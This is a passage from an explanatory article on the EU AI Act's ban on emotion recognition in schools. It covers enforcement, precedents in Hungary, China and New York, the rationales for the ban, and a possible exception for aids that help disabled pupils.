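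A school or clinic can also take on the manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies someone else's system or uses it for a high-risk purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For example, a clinic that added software to read children's emotions to an ordinary storytelling robot would have to document and test the robot as if the clinic had built it.

### Enforcement so far, and other countries

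National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine for emotion recognition in a school. Companies may have stopped offering such products in Europe. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that supervision is split among many authorities, so it is also possible that nobody is looking for these products.

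The closest precedent came in 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers from their voices. The authority ordered the bank to stop, and stressed that employees were vulnerable because they were subordinate to their employer. Pupils depend on their school in a similar way, so a parent could make the same argument to a data protection authority.

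A law professor told Sixth Tone that China had no law regulating facial recognition when the Hangzhou system was introduced. The education ministry called for tighter rules on data collection in schools in 2019, but in Jinhua and Nanjing it was public outcry that ended the measurements. Public outcry can only stop monitoring that people know about. At a Beijing school that was testing Hanwang's cameras, one boy learned what the cameras did from a leaked photograph on social media, and most of his classmates still didn't know months later.

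New York State bans facial recognition in schools altogether. This makes a face scan at the school gate illegal, which the EU's Article 5(1)(f) does not. If the ban covers only software that identifies people by their faces, New York might still allow a camera that scores attention without identifying anyone, though that camera would probably break the EU rule. In November 2024, the UN's special rapporteur on the right to education recommended that countries ban facial recognition from educational institutions.

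### Weak science and unequal power

The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the European ban. One is that emotion recognition is unreliable, since people express the same emotion differently in different cultures and situations. The research on children's faces and gaze supports this. But the software may improve, and if unreliability were the only objection, the ban would then lose its justification.

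The other reason is that schools and employers have power over the people they monitor, which better software would not change. A school can mark, punish and expel a pupil, and the law professor who spoke to Sixth Tone doubted that parents would risk their child's future by opposing it. Accurate scores could even make things worse for a pupil, because a score that is usually right is harder to dispute than one known to be unreliable.

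Hanwang's manager made a reasonable case for his cameras. He said that teachers pay most attention to the cleverest and the naughtiest pupils, and that a camera would also cover the average ones. Uneven attention is a real problem in a class of 50, but a school could reduce it without inferring anyone's emotions. For example, it could count how often each pupil answers a question, and the teacher could then call on those who had not answered all week.

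The ban is harder to defend when it affects a disabled pupil who needs help to be understood. Suppose a girl who doesn't speak becomes distressed before she hits herself. Her mother recognises the signs, but a new teaching assistant doesn't. A wristband calibrated to the girl might warn him in time to turn off a noisy projector. The ban doesn't apply if the wristband detects pain, which the Act treats as a physical state, but the school needs an exception if it detects fear. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that pain and fatigue can produce expressions that look like emotions, so the manufacturer may not know whether its device is detecting pain or fear.

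The school could argue that the wristband serves a medical or safety purpose. But medical certification is expensive, and a small company might decide that a few hundred special schools are not worth the cost. A school might also avoid the device for fear of a fine, even if an authority would have allowed it.

The certification requirement is reasonable, though, because aids of this kind need good evidence and there is little so far. In the wristband study in American hospitals, models trained on one patient did poorly in new sessions. An assistant who trusted an unreliable wristband might miss signs he would otherwise have learned to recognise. For now, the ban probably keeps few effective aids out of schools.

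The guidelines already allow call-centre staff to practise with emotion recognition if the results do not reach the people who decide on their promotion, and trainee actors and teachers to use it in role-play if the results cannot affect their evaluation. The European Commission, which has promised to review the guidelines regularly, could propose a similar arrangement for disabled pupils. Only the pupil and the person supporting her would see the output, and the school could not keep it or use it to assess her. If the Act's wording does not allow this, the EU would have to amend the Act.
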